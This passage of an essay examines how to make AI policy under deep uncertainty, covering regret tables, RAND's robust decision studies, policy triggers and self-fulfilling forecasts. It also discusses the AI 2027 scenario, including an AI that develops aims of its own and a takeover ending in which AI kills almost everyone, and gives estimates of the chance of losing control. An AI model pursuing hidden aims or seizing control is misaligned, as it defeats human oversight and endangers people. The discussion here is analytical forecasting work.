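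Next, the analysts looked for what the failures had in common. Of six uncertain factors, three mattered, and only in combination: rainfall fell by at least 10 per cent, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The agency could now look for changes to the plan that addressed this combination. In one version, the agency took the same first steps but compared supply with demand every five years and acted if the gap passed a set limit. This version failed in about 30 cases. Adding more recycling and storage at the start reduced that to 25. If none of the new plans had been good enough, the participants could have repeated the steps with others.

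The original plan failed in 120 of the 200 cases, but that would mean a 60 per cent chance of failure only if all the cases were equally likely. The agency could see that checking every five years was an improvement without settling how likely each case was. According to Lempert and colleagues, the analysis also helped to win over customers who doubted climate change.

The same method showed that an official forecast depended on one assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office calculated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND ran its own model thousands of times with different values for 17 inputs. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40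 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The guarantee saved money at almost any share above zero.

### Three policies for three futures

An example with invented numbers shows how this might work for AI. A government can wait, it can build up its ability to test AI systems and adapt as it learns more, or it can impose strict limits now. The table gives each policy's total cost, including any damage AI does, in three futures. The number in brackets is the *regret*, or how much more the policy costs than the cheapest policy for that future.

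| Policy | Progress levels off | Steady progress | Fast takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 40 (25) | 100 (80) | 80 |
| Build up testing and adapt | 10 (10) | 15 (0) | 60 (40) | 40 |
| Strict limits now | 50 (50) | 30 (15) | 20 (0) | 50 |

If takeoff is fast, for example, waiting leads to a loss of 100 and strict limits to a loss of 20, so the regret of waiting is 80. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here, that policy is building up testing and adapting.

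The rule uses no probabilities, but the table also shows what somebody would have to believe to prefer another policy. Let p be the chance of a fast takeoff, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. Strict limits cost 40 less than adapting if takeoff is fast, and on average 27.5 more if it isn't. They are cheaper on average only if

$$40p > 27.5(1-p)$$

which means that p has to be above about 41 per cent. Two forecasters who put the chance of a fast takeoff at 10 and 35 per cent disagree a great deal about AI, but on these figures they should choose the same policy.

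The answer depends on which futures are in the table. Suppose somebody adds an even faster takeoff, in which the three policies lead to losses of 200, 150 and 60. The regret of adapting rises to 90, and strict limits become the best choice. Somebody else then adds a future in which strict limits let a hostile country take the lead, and the losses are 50, 60 and 150. Strict limits now have a regret of 100, and adapting is best again. Each side can get the policy it wants by adding futures, as each side in the railway dispute could get the spreadsheet it wanted.

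The choice also depends on which policies are listed, including ones nobody would choose. In the original three futures, a complete ban on large training runs would lead to losses of 100, 90 and 0. Its largest regret is 100, so the government would reject it. But because the ban's loss in a fast takeoff is 0, adding it to the list raises the regret of adapting in that future from 40 to 60, and strict limits win with a largest regret of 50.

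A computer can make the choice of futures less arbitrary. In an early study of carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology, Robalino and Lempert had an algorithm look for futures that were as varied as possible while fitting economic theory and the history of 1950 to 2000. It found 1,611 futures, whose emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. But the study excluded futures in which technology spread faster than it ever had. That rule may be reasonable for power stations, but in a study of AI it would rule out, before anyone ran the model, many of the futures that worry the AI Futures Project.

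People who write scenarios by hand face the same choice. CFG's *The future of AI* gives policymakers five futures for testing their policies, chosen for variety as well as plausibility. The futures range from a new "AI winter", in which progress and investment stall, to an intelligence explosion. Deciding that a future is plausible enough to include looks like a rough judgement of its probability, and the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask in *Tough enough?* whether robust decision making relies on such judgements. It probably can't avoid them completely. But deciding whether a fast takeoff belongs in the table is easier than estimating whether its chance is 10 or 35 per cent.

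### Writing AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells one story in detail instead of running hundreds of cases. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, comes close to automating all its coding early in 2027, and China steals its AI. By the end of the year, AI has improved itself until it is far better than people at every intellectual task. Signs appear that it has aims of its own, and a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain carries on, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, and people keep control, though possibly only a few of them.

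The team wrote the story one period at a time. They started with the months up to mid-2025, continued until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people. They write that they aimed for predictive accuracy. When they published, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were later.

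In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland describes a looser connection between the story and the project's forecasting models than many readers assumed. The team finished its forecast of computing power early and put the figures straight into the story. It also listed several possible goals for the AI and used the one it thought most likely. The forecasts of timelines and takeoff came later and influenced the spacing of the milestones, but the team made few changes because moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

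Kokotajlo gives a similar account. He originally chose 2027 because it was his median for AGI, based on general arguments and a very crude early version of one of the models. Later modelling and some new evidence moved his median to 2028. The team considered moving the story to 2028 but decided against it because that wouldn't have changed its implications. He says they would have rewritten it if the model had made 2027 implausible.

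The errors that titotal found in the timelines equation don't refute the story, since the story's date didn't come from that equation. But the equation also supports the story less than readers may have thought. The forecasters already had a date in mind when they built it, and they used it mainly to explain their reasoning and check that the date was reasonable.

### The cost of detail

Every detail added to a scenario is another way for it to be wrong. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. The steps in a good scenario usually aren't independent, because each makes the next more likely. If the first step has an 80 per cent chance, and each later one has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is about 50 per cent.

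Lifland accepts that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. He defends detail because it gives other people something definite to disagree with and shows whether a general idea such as "AI takeover" can be worked out step by step. The team tried for some time to write a hopeful ending in which making AI safe took longer than a few months, but couldn't make the international politics believable. That should worry anyone who expects the work to take years, although other writers might have succeeded.

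Choosing the most likely event at every point doesn't solve the problem either. Lifland imagines that each month has a 3 per cent chance of some extraordinary event. A writer who always chooses the likelier outcome will never include one. But over five years the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.97^{60} \approx 84\%$$

so a story without any would be unrealistic. He thinks AI 2027 probably contained too few such events. Putting one in gives critics an easy target, because that particular event is almost certain not to happen.

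A low probability for the story doesn't imply a low probability for its outcome. If 40 different stories each had a 1 per cent chance and all ended with AI in control, the chance of that outcome would be 40 per cent. Lifland, a co-author, thinks that people would lose control by the end of 2027 in the first ending, whatever the AI did afterwards. He is much less sure that everyone would die. Even if misaligned AI took over, he puts the chance that it would kill everyone below 50 per cent, partly because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources.

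He also sees an advantage in scenarios feeling more real than abstract arguments. This is also a danger, because the details that make a story vivid make it less probable. After publication, many readers focused on the year in the title. Lifland had hoped for good alternative scenarios, which would have helped correct this, but he was disappointed by how few appeared.

### A scenario that recommends

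The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what its authors think governments should do. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan also requires AI companies to be more open and spreads power across more companies and countries. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story simply assumes the government does what the authors recommend. Lifland told AXRP before publication that writing a scenario forces the team to work out what rules a treaty would need and what each side would try to do.

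One critic argued that AI 2040 is really an "optimistic forecast", something between a prediction and a recommendation. The project had paid this critic as a consultant and then asked them to publish their remaining criticisms alongside the scenario. A pure recommendation can be sound even if governments probably won't follow it, but readers of AI 2040 can't easily tell which parts the authors want and which they included only to be realistic. In the story, people hand control of the world to AI in 2040, two years after the alignment of AI becomes a science. The authors might think this is the best possible date, or the latest one that governments would accept. The critic would prefer a much slower handover and advised the authors to remove all dates after the treaty, because the pace should depend on research and on what voters want.

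The critic also thought AI 2027 accepts a sharp takeoff too readily. AI has done extremely well on tests in the past decade, but it has changed the world much less than its scores would have led people to expect. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing to his record of published predictions and to AI companies' revenue, which had grown faster than AI 2027 predicted. He also argued that using AI to speed up AI research is itself an effect on the world, and probably the most important one.

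A reader commenting on the announcement of AI 2040 pointed out that the scenario considers many courses of events, but not one in which the US government takes over the AI companies. The reader thinks the government has strong political reasons to do so. Whether or not a takeover is likely, a treaty plan that relies on private companies would have to change if one happened.

### Acting on a flawed model

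titotal's complaint about AI 2027 went beyond its equations. People were making serious decisions about their lives because of what titotal considered shoddy toy models, and titotal thought that nobody should popularise such forecasts. Instead, people should make plans that can cope with extreme uncertainty and avoid doing anything that would turn out very badly if they were wrong.

A reader who works on AI governance accepted most of the technical criticism but not this conclusion. Someone who ignores a bad model still acts on some other picture of the future, often the unexamined belief that things will go on as before. The reader thought most of the decisions people had described, such as saving less for a few years or delaying a family, were reasonable hedges. In policy work, there may also be no plan that suits every timeline. If AGI is a few years away, it makes sense to work with the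 current government now, but if it is thirty years away, spending a decade gaining expertise may be better.

Bankes similarly argues that in policy, doing nothing is also a decision. But he is as worried as titotal about how bad models affect their users. Such models can displace careful thought and give "scientific costume" to self-serving opinions. Lifland accepted some of titotal's corrections but rejects nearly all of the argument against this sort of exercise.

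How much harm a flawed model does depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs £5,000 and would save £100,000 if a superhuman coder arrived by the end of 2027. It is worth taking if the chance of that is above 5 per cent. Corrections to the AI 2027 model lowered the chance with Lifland's inputs from about 55 to about 30 per cent, so the precaution is worth taking either way. If it cost £40,000, it would be worth taking only above 40 per cent, so someone who relied on the first version of the model would have paid for it, and someone who waited for the corrected version would not. titotal's warning therefore applies mainly to expensive decisions, while the reader's defence of hedging applies mainly to cheap ones.

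### Triggers and how late they come

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than treat them as dates to plan around. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible and would matter a great deal. Forecasts would also be more useful if they were conditional. A minister can't work out from a 20 per cent chance of some event whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance.

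They also recommend deciding in advance what evidence would make a government reconsider its plans. Two of their triggers are AI completing several-week software projects without help and AI systems largely automating more than half of AI research. Different policies should respond to different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do in tests, because an AI system that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait until jobs or wages change, though governments need to build the system for delivering it years earlier.

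Sarma and colleagues doubt that such triggers should set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were supposed to challenge it for years, yet no single milestone changed policy much. The right threshold is hard to choose beforehand, and people argue about what it means when AI reaches it. The companies also hold the best evidence about automated research and may not want to share it, as Anthropic's redactions showed.

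A trigger is also useless if it comes too late. Suppose that a new law takes R months to pass, and that the government wants it in force before AI systems reach a time horizon of H. If the horizon doubles every D months, the government has to start when the horizon is

$$H \times 2^{-R/D}$$

Suppose H is 2,000 hours, or about a year of work, and the law takes 18 months to pass. If horizons double every seven months, the trigger is about 340 hours, or eight weeks of work. If they double every four months, it is about 88 hours, or two weeks. A government that sets the trigger at eight weeks will pass its law almost eight months late if horizons double every four months, so it needs a forecast of the growth rate to choose its trigger. It also needs a way to measure the horizon, and both triggers are beyond the 16-hour limit of METR's current estimates.

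Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that under the shortest timelines, developments could overtake much of the preparation they recommend. Annual reviews would be too slow, and governments might have to make the most important decisions before the evidence was available. They take this as a reason to start now, beginning with measures that are quick to carry out and useful in most futures, such as hiring people who can test AI systems.

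In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. Resilience appeals to planners partly because it doesn't require an exact forecast. A hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers is better off whether AI-assisted hackers attack it in 2027 or 2035, and also if a flood cuts off the power. But planners still have to decide which dangers to prepare for and how much to spend. Resilience also helps most with damage from which people can recover, so it offers little to someone who expects the first ending of AI 2027.

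### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment and slow it. Forecasts can also reach people with the power to change the outcome. US Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios.

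Moore's law began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. The semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its plans, so that chipmakers, investors and governments could prepare for the same rate of progress. Gordon Moore said in 1996 that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the curve. The law's long success is therefore evidence about both the technology and what an industry can do when it shares a target. Limits on perplexity like those Pachocki proposes would have a similar effect, since the trend in loss would then depend partly on what developers had agreed.

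The critic of AI 2040 fears a more dangerous self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a plan meant to stop a race between the United States and China could help to start it. The scenario assumes that the two countries will race unless a treaty prevents it. The critic thinks that both governments may become cautious anyway, because AI will threaten the balance of power inside each country, and that describing a race as the natural course of events makes one more likely.

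A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 60 per cent chance if governments do nothing and a 10 per cent chance if they act, and that the chance they act is equal to the probability that a trusted forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 60 per cent, the true chance falls to

$$0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 30\%$$

so the announcement makes itself wrong. If q is the announced figure, it stays correct only if

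$$q = 0.6(1-q) + 0.1q$$

which gives 40 per cent. In this example the forecaster can find a figure that remains true after people hear it, but only by knowing how they will react. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, nobody can tell from that alone whether the forecaster was too gloomy or the warning worked.

One way to score such forecasts fairly is to make them conditional. The forecaster would publish both the 60 per cent and the 10 per cent forecasts, and we would later check only the one whose condition came true. The AI Futures Project's dates already assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so if governments adopt a plan like the one in AI 2040, we will never find out whether those dates were right.
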